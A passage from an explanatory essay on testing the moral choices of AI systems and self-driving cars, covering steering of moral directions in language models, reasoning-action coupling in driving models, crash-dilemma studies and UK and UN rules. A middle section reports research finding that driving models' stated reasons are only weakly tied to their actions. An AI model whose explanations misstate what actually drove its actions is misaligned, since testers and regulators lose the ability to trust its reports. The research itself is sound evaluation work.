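Here *h* is the original list of activations, *v* is the direction and *α* sets how far the activations move along *v*. With *α* = 5, the activations in the example become (6, −2) and the score rises to 5.2. In this method, which the researchers call steering, the later layers use the changed activations and the researchers check whether the answer changes.

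In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues applied both steps to 14 models. They built directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity from about 200 scenarios each, and checked them on Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same concerns. They then steered each model while it answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers roughly tracked the steering. For example, steering a model towards care increased the weight its answers gave to care, and steering it the other way reduced that weight.

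This is good evidence that these models contain something that tracks moral concerns and can affect their answers. But agreeing with a statement on a questionnaire is very different from deciding whether to call an ambulance. Steering also shifted the models' answers about political ideology, so the directions affect more than the concerns they are named after.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) came closer to examining how a model decides. Shi gave three small models moral scenarios and asked whether an action was acceptable, either under a stated social rule or given its effects on people. One direction in the models' activations distinguished the two kinds of question almost perfectly, and steering along it changed the models' judgements. In a hand-written set where the two kinds of question had opposite right answers, steering one model raised its score on the rule questions from four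 out of ten to seven and left its score on the effects questions at eight.

It would be easy to conclude that Shi had found where a model chooses between following rules and weighing consequences. Several of Shi's own results count against this:

- On 32 freshly worded questions, the internal measurement identified the kind of question 19 times, which coin tosses would equal or beat about 19% of the time. A simple search for telltale words managed 24.
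- On neutral prompts, the measurement showed no relation to the style of reasoning the model used of its own accord.
- Pushes in random directions also moved the judgements, though less than half as far.
- Removing the direction made almost no difference.

Steering shows that a direction is sufficient to change a judgement, but not that it is necessary or that the network ordinarily uses it. A passenger who grabs the wheel can turn a self-driving car, but the car doesn't normally steer that way. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to how people frame a question.

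Findings from one model may not hold for another. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found that steering one large model strengthened the link between accuracy and keeping to one ethical framework, while steering another erased it. Someone testing a care robot would need to repeat the measurements on the model inside it, which requires access to the model's internal numbers, and many companies don't give outsiders that access.

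If she had it, she could look for a direction that tracks the length of the contract, suppress it, and see whether the robot still sent the message. A change in the robot's choice would be strong evidence that the contract mattered, but the lack of one would prove little, because the network may store the same information in several places. She would also have to suspect the contract before running the test. Yu and colleagues partly avoid this problem with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many simpler features without anyone naming them beforehand. In one model, the features for care separated into physical suffering and emotional distress. Someone still has to work out what each feature means. In this study, another language model wrote the descriptions and people checked them.

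### Modular cars and end-to-end cars

How much of this a car needs depends on how its makers built it. A modular system divides driving into stages. Perception lists what is on the road, prediction estimates where each thing will go, and planning chooses a path. An end-to-end system uses a single network that turns camera images into a path without producing such a list.

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian far from any crossing. In a modular car, an engineer can check the list of objects that the perception stage detected. If the pedestrian is missing from the list, perception failed. If she is on it, the fault is in a later stage. Each stage may itself be a network that nobody can interpret, but the engineer at least knows which one to examine. An end-to-end car has no such list, so she would have to look for the pedestrian in the network's activations. But a list omits anything its designers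 didn't create a category for, such as a man hidden behind a mattress except for his legs. An end-to-end network might respond to the legs without needing a category for him.

Some recent driving models seem easier to inspect because they write a sentence about the scene before they produce a path. A model might write that it will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether four such models do what they write.

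Researchers let each driving model write its reason, replaced that reason with a different one, and let the model produce a path from the altered text. For example, they replaced a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one that called the path clear. Any change of wording can change the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. If the false sentence moved the path by 50 centimetres and the paraphrase moved it by 30 (invented figures), the change in meaning would account for 20. Changing the meaning of the reasons had only a small effect compared with blanking out the cameras.

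A self-driving car may be safer if its actions depend only weakly on the text it generates. If the text calls the path clear while the cameras show a woman on the crossing, the car should trust its cameras. Weak dependence also doesn't prove that the car's original explanation for stopping was false, since the sight of the pedestrian could have caused both the explanation and the stop. But the network would then have produced the two separately, so we can't assume that the explanation gives the actual reason the car stopped.

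Manalu and colleagues therefore also tested three of the models by digitally removing the object each model had named and running the model again on the altered images. If the pedestrian was the reason for stopping, the car should no longer stop. They conclude from the two tests that the models' stated reasons are only weakly tied to what the cars do, though the failings differ between models.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes driving models whose planning scores barely fell when researchers removed the written reasoning, but fell sharply when they removed data on the car's own motion and its route. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes. Further training often brought the model's path closer to an expert driver's even when its stated reasons did not improve.

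Developers can train a model's stated reasons and actions to agree more closely. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a model when its description of the scene, its justification and its path were consistent. The model then responded 1.6 times as well as a leading model to altered scenes of rare situations. But they point out that a model can produce consistent text and still compute its path without using that text. Checking for consistency can therefore prove that something is wrong, but not that the stated reason produced the manoeuvre.

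Mismatches between the text and the car's path are still worth catching. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how to monitor for them while the car is driving. This requires turning a phrase such as "yield to the van" into a form a computer can compare with a list of positions, which is hard because the text describes things relative to the scene, while the path contains only coordinates.

According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), guaranteed limits on what these driving models do come mainly from rule-based layers outside the network, which can block or replace the path it proposes. A tester can read those rules in full and learn what the car will never be allowed to do, provided its sensors are right, but not how it chooses among the remaining options.

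### People misreport their reasons too

A defender of machines can fairly reply that people are no better. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some statements were general principles, and others concerned current disputes, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime.

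The survey was on a clipboard, and a slip of paper with some of the statements printed on it covered part of the first page. When participants folded the page over the back, the slip stuck there and exposed versions of the statements with the opposite meaning, while the ratings stayed the same. The experimenters then asked each person to read aloud and explain three answers, two of which the trick had reversed. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should not monitor e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should.

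Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals, and three independent raters judged that 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals. Even when the original rating was a 1 or a 9, nearly a third of the reversals went unnoticed.

The participants were explaining an answer they had never given, whereas the models were explaining their own, so the study is not quite the human version of the planted hint. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* describes a closer parallel, the magician's force, in which a magician makes a volunteer pick a certain card and the volunteer insists that she chose freely. Hall and colleagues still show how easily people produce convincing reasons that played no part in their answer. Taya,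 Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have replicated the basic finding in various areas, though many questions about it remain open.

People's explanations of their choices are unreliable too, so a rule that banned machines merely for giving unreliable explanations would also ban people from driving and nursing. This is a good argument against such a rule, but it doesn't make the machine's explanations any more reliable.

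A hospital hiring a nurse and an examiner passing a learner driver both know enough about people that they don't have to rely only on the candidate's account of her reasons. Evaluators know less about a new model, so they depend more on its explanation of its choices, even though that explanation is less reliable than a person's.

A machine has one advantage over the nurse, which is that a tester can rerun its decision as often as she likes, changing one fact to see whether it decides the same way. Nobody can take the nurse back to Tuesday morning to do this. If the robot says that it told the family because the old man was in danger, the tester can run the case again without the danger, and then with the danger restored but the contract already renewed for ten years.

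## How researchers have tested the moral choices of autonomous vehicles

A tester can rerun a self-driving car's decision with one fact changed, but she still needs a way to check whether the decision was right. Software engineers call this a test oracle. For a program that adds up bills, the oracle can be a calculator. The right oracle is much less obvious for a car that has to hit one of two people, and researchers have tried several.

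| Method | Input | Output compared | Test oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving simulator | A road with people in both lanes | The lane a driver takes | What most drivers did |
| Driving stories | A driver, a traffic rule and an outcome | A rating of what the driver did | The average rating |
| Language models on crash dilemmas | A written dilemma | The group the model spares | The average answer in the Moral Machine survey |
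| Ride-based Turing test | A ride on a real road | A guess about who was driving | Passengers who can't tell software from a person |
| Metamorphic testing | Two scenes that differ in one feature | How the car's behaviour changes | A stated principle |

Only the ride-based test and metamorphic testing examine software that drives. Researchers use the simulators and stories to study people, and they hope that developers will build the results into cars.

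### Driving simulators

Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, put 216 volunteers in a virtual-reality car. The car drove through fog towards people at a steady 36 km/h, and the volunteers had about four seconds to use the arrow keys to choose between two lanes. Fifteen didn't finish because they felt sick or objected to the task, and another 12 repeatedly failed the practice runs. The results come from the other 189, whose average age was 24.

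Nearly all participants hit the smaller group. When they had to hit either one adult or two, only 7 of the 189 hit the two. Twelve participants hit the larger group when it had four adults, and 7 did when it had six. Participants also tended to spare the young. Since children are shorter than adults, the researchers added a kneeling adult as tall as the child, and participants still tended to spare the child.

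In another scene, one adult stood on the pavement and two to seven stood in the street. Most participants drove onto the pavement to save the larger group, although the researchers had expected them to treat it as a safe place. In a mountain scene, the only way to avoid a group was to drive off a cliff. About half of the participants were willing to do this for a group of any size, and most of the others were willing if the group was large enough.

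The willingness to drive off the cliff is surprising, since Bonnefon and colleagues found that few people wanted to buy a car that would sacrifice them. But the cliff was virtual, so participants risked no injury by choosing it. Some also said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill a pedestrian, so those who stayed on the road may have been weighing their own death against other people's injuries. The headset may not have made the choices more realistic either. *Goodness behind a wheel* cites a study that compared written dilemmas, desktop video and immersive virtual reality and found no significant difference in whom people sacrificed.

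Faulhaber and colleagues doubt that machines should copy human behaviour just to please customers. They warn that this may involve a naturalistic fallacy, which means inferring what people ought to do from what they do. They also cite Arnold and Scheutz's case for transparent reasoning, and point out that German law forbids weighing one human life against another. Yet they make the same inference themselves at the end, when they offer their results as a basis for programming cars on the grounds that the results describe how drivers would behave "and therefore what is seen fit as behavior".

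The simulator would also not reveal that Car B brakes only for people near marked crossings, because participants could change lanes but not brake. If a developer copied their choices into Car B, it would steer away from the larger group but still not slow down for anyone between crossings.

### Everyday driving decisions

Most drivers never have to choose whom to kill, but they often make smaller decisions, such as whether to stop for a yellow light. In AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, Veljko Dubljević of North Carolina State University says that accidents often begin with such decisions. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) says that comparing a car with a careful human driver doesn't fully cover them, because such comparisons concentrate on critical events, such as another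 car cutting in.

Dubljević and his colleagues use the agent, deed and consequence model, in which people judge a situation by the character and intentions of the person acting, what she does, and what happens as a result. In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) tested the model on 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one story, a parent who is late for the school run comes to a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive, either stops or speeds up, and either gets the child to school on time or has a minor accident, which makes eight versions. A second story, about a man driving a cat to the vet, also has eight versions. Each participant read one version of each story and rated what the driver did from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable).

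The researchers scored each component as +1 if it was good and −1 if it was bad. Obeying the traffic rule raised the average rating by 2.7 points, a good character by about 2.1 and a good outcome by 1.1. Since going from −1 to +1 is a change of two, each component contributes half of its difference, and ratings averaged about 5. That suggests a rough formula:

rating ≈ 5 + 1.0*A* + 1.4*D* + 0.5*C*

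A caring parent (*A* = +1) who speeds through the light (*D* = −1) and arrives on time (*C* = +1) would get 5 + 1.0 − 1.4 + 0.5 = 5.1. The formula leaves out the ways in which the components affect each other, which the average ratings for character and rule-keeping show:

| | Breaks the rule | Obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bad character | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Good character | 4.6 | 7.8 |

The philosophers rated obeying the rule 7.8 when the driver had a good character and 4.7 when the driver had a bad one. They were supposed to rate what the driver did, but they seem to have rated the driver as well. Scanlon would probably say that the driver's character affected the meaning of the stop but not whether it was permissible.

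It is also unclear what a car's character would be. *Goodness behind a wheel* suggests people may see something like character in a car's goals and driving style, such as how hard it accelerates. Pflanzer and colleagues propose scoring a car's agent, deed and consequence between 0 and 1 and weighting each by its importance.

Suppose Car B misses a woman by half a metre as she crosses the road between marked crossings. The outcome is good, because nobody was hurt. In places where pedestrians have to give way between crossings, a tester might score the deed as good too. If the tester leaves character at zero, the car gets 5 + 1.4 + 0.5 = 6.9, a respectable rating, even though it would have hit the woman if she had walked a little more slowly. Pflanzer and colleagues recognise the general problem. Their stories include what happened, so lucky drivers get better ratings than unlucky ones who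 took the same risk. The researchers think people should judge cars by expected consequences instead. That would lower Car B's score, but only if the tester knew how likely the car was to hit someone, which is what the test was meant to find out.

Dubljević says in the press release that philosophers of every school reached the same conclusions, that "we can generalize the findings", and that the technique has great potential for training AI. The evidence for these claims was thin in 2025. The story about the cat explained hardly any of the variation in the ratings, so the result rested mainly on one story about a yellow light. Only 37 of the philosophers fell into the group that gave most weight to rules and duties, too few to detect any but a large difference between the schools.

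In the follow-up in *Goodness behind a wheel*, 457 professional ethicists judged slightly adapted versions of the same two stories. About half read them and the rest watched computer-generated video clips. Again the researchers found no sign that the schools weighed the three components differently. This is better evidence that the schools agree, because each school had more than 140 members this time.

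But the average effect of obeying the rule almost disappeared, falling from 2.7 points to a statistically insignificant 0.14, because the two formats produced opposite results. Ethicists who watched the clips rated drivers who obeyed the rule 1.7 points higher than those who broke it, while ethicists who read the stories rated the obedient drivers 1.4 points lower. The researchers suggest that readers may have seen the violations as minor or justified, but their experiment can't show whether this is true. A good character raised the ratings in both formats, and it also mattered strongly to 146 students who watched clips on a 360-degree screen.

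This is awkward for anyone training a car on such ratings. A car trained on the written stories could learn that running the light is slightly better than stopping, and one trained on the clips could learn the opposite. The developer would have to choose between the two sets of ratings, with no reason in the ratings themselves to prefer either.

### Language models and crash dilemmas

Carmakers have been exploring how to use large language models in cars, for example to interpret traffic situations. This led Kazuhiro Takemoto to give such models the dilemmas from the Moral Machine, the online survey about which people a self-driving car should spare. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all now obsolete. Each model answered up to 50,000 dilemmas with "Case 1" or "Case 2".

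Takemoto then calculated nine preferences for each model, such as humans over pets or more people over fewer. As in the survey, each preference is a difference between two probabilities. A preference of 0.6 for humans over pets, which is about what the survey's respondents showed, means sparing the humans in 80% of such dilemmas and the pets in 20%.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to the survey's averages. PaLM 2 was furthest from them, partly because it slightly favored saving the smaller group. When Takemoto asked for the reason, the answer was often that fewer people would die, which was false. PaLM 2's answers included the same reason when the two groups were equal in size, so its apparent preference for saving fewer people may have been a counting error.

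bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the comparison to 52 models. They found that many models shared people's preferences but held them much more strongly. GPT-4's preference for humans over pets was above 0.9, which means that it spared the humans at least 95% of the time. That may well be an improvement on people. But its preference for women over men was 0.4, while people's was only 0.1, and it is hard to see that as an improvement.

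Newer versions of a model did not reliably match people's choices better than older ones. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to choose between passengers and pedestrians, two early versions spared the pedestrians in about 15% of dilemmas, and the next version spared them in about 85%. If a fleet of cars had relied on this model, a routine software update could have changed whom the cars protected.

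The largest of these studies is Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, which covers 75 models and model settings. It measures how far each one is from the survey's averages with the formula

*D* = √Σ(*m*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)²

where *m*ᵢ is the model's figure for one of the nine preferences and *h*ᵢ is the human figure. Larger models were closer to people, with *D* roughly proportional to *S*^(−0.10), where *S* is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). A model ten times as large is therefore about 21% closer, since 10^(−0.10) is about 0.79. Halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Size explained about half of the variation between models. Models that reason before they answer were also closer to people, especially among the smaller ones, but a model's release date made no detectable difference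 once the analysis took size into account.

Takemoto describes this as progress in moral judgement. LaCroix would object that it measures agreement with opinion, and the formula strengthens his objection. Suppose one model matches people on every preference except age, which it ignores. People's preference for the young is about 0.5, so this model's distance from them is also about 0.5. A second model matches people on everything except pets, where its preference for humans is 0.2 and people's is 0.6. Its distance is 0.4, so it counts as the better match. But it kills the humans in 40% of the dilemmas between humans and pets, whereas the first model, by ignoring age, only does what a German ethics commission asked of all self-driving cars. Later versions of GPT-3.5 did have a preference of 0.2 for humans over pets.

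None of these dilemmas could reveal the fault in Car B. In Takemoto's 2023 study, each dilemma begins with a sudden brake failure, and the instructions to the model place the pedestrians on a zebra crossing. Car B fails when its brakes work and the pedestrian is not on a zebra crossing.

### A Turing test for passengers

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards human-compatible autonomous car*, ran a version of Turing's test without conversation in Guangzhou, China. Sixty-nine people rode in the back of a car, where a thick black drape hid the driver's area from them. The route was a 3.4-kilometre circuit on real roads, divided into three stages. Either a person or self-driving software made by the company WeRide drove each stage. After each one, the passengers said whether they thought the driver was human or AI, or that they weren't sure.

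If "AI" counts as 0, "not sure" as 0.5 and "human" as 1, random answers should average 0.5. When the software drove, the average was only around 0.33, so Li and colleagues concluded that passengers could detect the software and that it had failed the test. When a person drove, the average was around 0.46, not significantly different from chance.

An average below 0.5 doesn't by itself show that passengers could tell the drivers apart. People who expect a self-driving car may say "AI" whoever is driving, and a passenger who always said "AI" would seem to detect the software every time. Comparing the two drivers with each other is fairer, and that gap (0.33 against 0.46) is smaller than the gap between the software and chance. A third of the passengers were WeRide employees, who may have known what to look for.

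Passengers identified the software mainly by its sharp braking and rough starts, and associated smooth braking and a steady distance from the kerb with a human driver. But they did not rate the software as significantly less safe or less comfortable. Li and colleagues conjecture that the software failed to pass as human partly because it lacks some ability to understand what other people are thinking, but a jerky start seems to have a simpler explanation.

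A car's driving style is partly a moral matter. A car that drives close behind another or edges towards people on a crossing frightens them even if it never touches anyone, and a car that brakes unpredictably may cause a crash behind it. But the people best placed to judge this are outside the car, and Li and colleagues questioned only the passengers and asked them nothing about morality.

Car B might even do better in this test than a car that brakes for everyone. Suppose a man steps into the road between crossings. A car that makes an emergency stop for him throws its passengers forward, and they may blame poor software. Car B keeps driving smoothly, and if it misses him, the passengers behind the drape may never know he was there.

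### Changing one feature at a time

All of these methods compare choices with what people do, say or perceive. Metamorphic testing instead compares a program's answers with each other, as the consistency tests of language models do. Suppose an engineer can't check whether a route planner has found the shortest walk from the station to the museum. She can still ask it for the shortest walk back. If the two lengths differ, the planner has made a mistake, even though she doesn't know the right length. A rule that connects two answers in this way is called a metamorphic relation.

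Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, apply this to crashes that a car can no longer avoid. They begin with the problem that people and countries disagree about whom a car should protect, so no list of right answers exists. Instead they propose four principles that they think are widely accepted:

1. Treat people equally, whatever their age, gender or other personal features.
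2. Protect human beings before animals.
3. Keep the number of casualties as low as possible.
4. Take account of who is obeying the traffic rules.

They then turn each principle into a relation. For equal treatment, it is

*r*(*s*₁) = *r*(*s*₂) and *p*(*s*₁) ≠ *p*(*s*₂) → π(*s*₁) = π(*s*₂)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are two scenes, *r* represents features that are allowed to affect the car's decision, such as speeds, *p* represents personal features that are not, and π represents what the car does. The formula means that if two scenes differ only in personal features, the car should do the same thing in both.

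Suppose an adult stands in front of a car and a child stands in the lane to its left. The car is going too fast to stop, so it swerves left and hits the child. The car may favor adults, or it may swerve left whenever something blocks its lane. To find out which, the tester swaps the adult and the child and runs the scene again.

| | Car that always swerves left | Car that favours adults |
|---|---|---|
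| Adult ahead, child to the left | Swerves and hits the child | Swerves and hits the child |
| Child ahead, adult to the left | Swerves and hits the adult | Goes straight and hits the child |

The car that always swerves left does the same thing in both scenes, so it satisfies the relation. The car that favours adults changes course to hit the child again, so it violates the relation. The tester can detect this bias without asking anyone whom the car should have hit.

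Tang and colleagues tried their method on one system, the driver built into a commercial simulator called VTD, and describe two violations. In one, an adult stood ahead of the car and a child stood to the left, and the car tended to hit the child when travelling at a speed such as 100 km/h. In the other, it hit a pedestrian instead of a boar. They don't report how many scenes they ran or how many violations they found, so the examples illustrate the method but give little indication of how often the system goes wrong.

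A violation also doesn't reveal its cause. Tang and colleagues cite research in which the vision systems of self-driving cars missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. A car that hits a child for this reason has no preference for adults, but the harm to the child is the same. Tang and colleagues suggest that engineers use the violations found in behavioural tests to look for the faulty component.

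A tester who took the relation about animals literally would penalise the best possible driving. The relation requires the probability of hitting a human to be strictly lower than the probability of hitting a pet, so a car that always avoids both would fail, because both probabilities are zero. The relation is presumably meant to cover only crashes that the car cannot avoid.

The principles can also conflict. If one person is crossing legally in one lane and five are crossing illegally in the other, the principle about casualties favours hitting the one, while the principle about traffic rules favours hitting the five. Tang and colleagues avoid some of these conflicts by keeping personal features the same when they vary the number of people. On a real street, both can differ at once, and the relations don't establish which principle should take priority.

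Testers using this method don't need to know what people would choose in each scene, but the method's principles still draw on moral experiments. Tang and colleagues cite the Moral Machine survey, among other sources, for the principles about animals and casualties. For the principle about traffic rules, they cite a survey in which 86% of respondents would hit a girl crossing on a red light rather than an elderly woman crossing on green. But the girl was straight ahead and the car had to swerve to hit the woman, so some respondents may have been choosing not to swerve.

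Tang and colleagues accept public opinion about pets and numbers but not about age, where their first principle follows the German ethics commission and rejects the Moral Machine users' preference for the young. This selective approach seems reasonable, but the survey can't justify it.

Their four relations would probably not catch Car B either, because the scenes they describe take place on a zebra crossing, where Car B treats adults and children alike. But they allow testers to add other widely accepted principles. One could be that distance from a crossing should make no difference when the car has time to stop. A tester who compared a run at a crossing with one far from it would find that Car B violates this principle.

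The fourth principle tells the car to consider whether a pedestrian is breaking the traffic rules, but it applies only when the car must hit somebody. Car B has working brakes and an empty road, so the principle doesn't excuse it, even if the pedestrian away from the crossing is breaking the rules.

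## What regulators and crash investigators ask of autonomous vehicles

A regulator who decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads needs a test oracle too. The recent British and UN rules use a careful human driver. This resembles the matching standard, except that somebody has to choose which drivers count, because people often drive carelessly. Under the rules, only drivers who pay attention and obey the law count.

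### A careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The section headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024) requires them to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads that are safer with these vehicles than without them. The official text marks the section as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force. In the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, ministers planned to have the detailed regulations by the second half of 2027.

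The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, contains ten draft principles and describes three possible standards that the Law Commissions proposed before the Act. A car could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The last is closest to judging cars against what people actually do, since the average includes drivers who are drunk or reading their phones. Everyone the commissions consulted wanted cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

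The Department proposes to set the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. Some respondents called this unambitious for a machine that can spot hazards sooner than a person, much as Arnold and Scheutz complain that the moral Turing test sets too low a standard. The Department answers that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that adding requirements to the international ones would probably delay cars that could prevent injuries. That is a reason to release a car that could be better, but it doesn't make every choice the car makes acceptable.

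The draft principles also make this standard very different from copying drivers. One requires vehicles to follow traffic law and the Highway Code, which tells drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist at up to 30 mph, whatever local drivers usually do. Another says that any data about human drivers should come from people who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the traffic rules, so the comparison is still with humans, but only with those who already meet an independent standard.

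Some people suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The Department decided against it because the first British fleets will be too small to produce enough data, collision rates differ between kinds of road, and the figures are available only once the cars are in use. It wants to test the cars' behaviour instead. Two government agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use for human drivers, initially to assess companies that want to run pilot services.

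According to the Department, vehicles that behave as careful and competent drivers do will collectively be as safe as those drivers. That inference is less secure for a car than for a learner driver, because a car might pass its test by following a braking rule that no learner would have. Knowing how the car decides would help, but the draft leaves explainability out of the principles, on the grounds that other parts of the regulatory system can deal with it better.

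### The reference driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) defines careful driving in numbers. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier separating opposing traffic. Such a system must avoid any crash that a competent and careful driver could have prevented. To identify those crashes, a manufacturer can simulate a model driver in three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, or the vehicle in front leaves the lane and reveals something stopped ahead.

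In the first of two models, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, or 1.15 seconds in all. On a dry road the car then slows at up to 0.774 *g*, which is 7.59 metres per second squared. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the braking rate, the stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

At 60 km/h, or 16.67 metres per second, this gives:

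| Stage | Figure in the regulation | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.4 s | 6.7 m |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 s | 12.5 m |
| Braking to a stop | 0.774 *g* | 18.3 m |
| Total | | 37.5 m |

The formula assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly. The regulation allows them 0.6 seconds, which lengthens the stop to about 42 metres if the force builds up evenly.

Unlike any real driver, the simulated driver in this model never looks away and takes exactly 0.4 seconds to judge every risk. The driver in the annex's second model is more cautious. At 60 km/h, that driver begins to react to a stationary obstacle about 50 metres ahead, gently at first and then harder if the gap is too short. The two models can therefore give different answers about whether a careful driver would have avoided a given crash.

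Researchers tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another vehicle had cut in, and neither behaved much like the drivers involved. One generally braked later than the drivers did and crashed in several cases where they had not. That would be a serious defect in a model meant to describe drivers, but it matters less in a standard, since a regulator can reasonably choose how much skill to demand. However, calling the result "a competent and careful driver" makes the chosen level of skill sound like one observed in real drivers.

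The regulation also requires more than its human models can do. It states that an automated system may be able to prevent some crashes that a human could not, and requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. Suppose a van swerves out of the lane and reveals a stationary lorry 40 metres ahead. The first model driver needs 42 metres to stop and hits the lorry. An automated car with the same brakes that started braking after 0.2 seconds would stop in about 27 metres, so the regulation requires it to avoid the crash.

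For pedestrians, the United Nations regulation sets a fixed standard instead of comparing the car with a human driver. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a person in plain view who crosses in front of it at no more than 5 km/h. Car B brakes for people only near marked crossings, and these roads have none, so it would fail the test on the first run.

### Audits and safety cases

Regulation 157 also requires manufacturers to describe the system's control strategies, list every input, and explain how each one affects what the car does. An official reading the list for Car B would see the distance to the nearest crossing and could ask why a braking system uses it. She would learn very little from such a list for an end-to-end system, whose inputs are the pixels from several cameras. Officials verify the documents through spot checks and tests, and can inspect confidential material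 at the manufacturer's premises.

A newer set of UN rules covers automated driving more generally, including cars that drive themselves on motorways but sometimes hand control back to the driver, and cars with no driver. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle rules, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and, for countries such as the United States and China that belong to a separate agreement, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Only the first requires countries that apply it to accept each other's approvals. In The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a UN official says he expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. The British consultation also expected early 2027, although WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported a wait of about a month.

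The new rules again require at least the safety of a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must submit a safety case, and the rules do not prescribe fixed test procedures. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. Draft wording summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers decide how to apply the human comparison, as long as they explain their method. They could use a model driver, a list of good driving behaviours or both, and no approach would be preferred.

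Suppose the maker of Car B claims in its safety case that the car stops for pedestrians as reliably as a careful driver, and offers 3,000 clean runs at a marked crossing as evidence. The claim covers pedestrians everywhere, but the evidence comes from one place. An auditor comparing the two could see this gap without already suspecting that the crossing affected the results. This is the main advantage of a safety case over a fixed pass-or-fail test.

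The disadvantage is that the company writes the case, so it decides what to claim and has an incentive to present evidence that supports the claim. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the rules set no single performance figure vehicles must reach, so a great deal depends on how well officials can argue with a manufacturer's engineers.

The rules also require audits of the company's safety management, meaning how it finds hazards, tests software and responds to incidents. These audits examine how people make the car, so they don't apply the mechanism standard, which concerns how the car makes decisions. A well-run company could still sell a car whose decisions nobody can explain, though good management is indirect evidence that somebody has looked for rules like Car B's. After release, manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting how their cars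 perform, which gives officials a chance to catch what the safety case left out.

### The German ban on weighing people

Germany's rules for unavoidable crashes go further than the UN's. Since 2021 the German Road Traffic Act has required autonomous cars to have a system that avoids and reduces harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must put human life above everything else. If it can only choose between harming different people, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

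This standard is independent of human choices and overrides them. A manufacturer could not lawfully program a car for German roads to favor the young, as Moral Machine users did, however many people shared that preference. It also could not use Evans and colleagues' method to give someone's claim to safety extra weight because of age or gender. It is less clear whether the standard forbids extra weight for anyone outside the car, because being on foot is not obviously a personal characteristic.

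The ban doesn't settle whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting five. The German ethics commission whose 2017 report preceded the law also opposed offsetting victims against one another, but thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. Designers therefore know which reasons are ruled out, but still have to choose among the rest.

Testers could use Tang and colleagues' method to look for violations, swapping an adult and a child and checking whether the car changes course. But a car can treat people unequally even if its software doesn't rank them. If its cameras miss children more often than adults, it will hit more children. The clause about personal characteristics was written for choices between people the car has detected, so it may not cover this fault. The Department for Transport's draft principle against a disproportionate increase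 in risk to any group would cover it, because that principle concerns the result, however the car arrived at it.

### How many miles are enough

Regulators could seemingly avoid most of these arguments by counting crashes. If self-driving cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, a regulator could allow them on the road without asking how they decide or whom they would spare.

The difficulty is that deaths are rare. In *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The calculation is the same as for clean runs on a test track, with miles in place of runs. If *p* is the human death rate per mile, a regulator can be 95% confident that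 the fleet's rate is lower after this many miles without a death:

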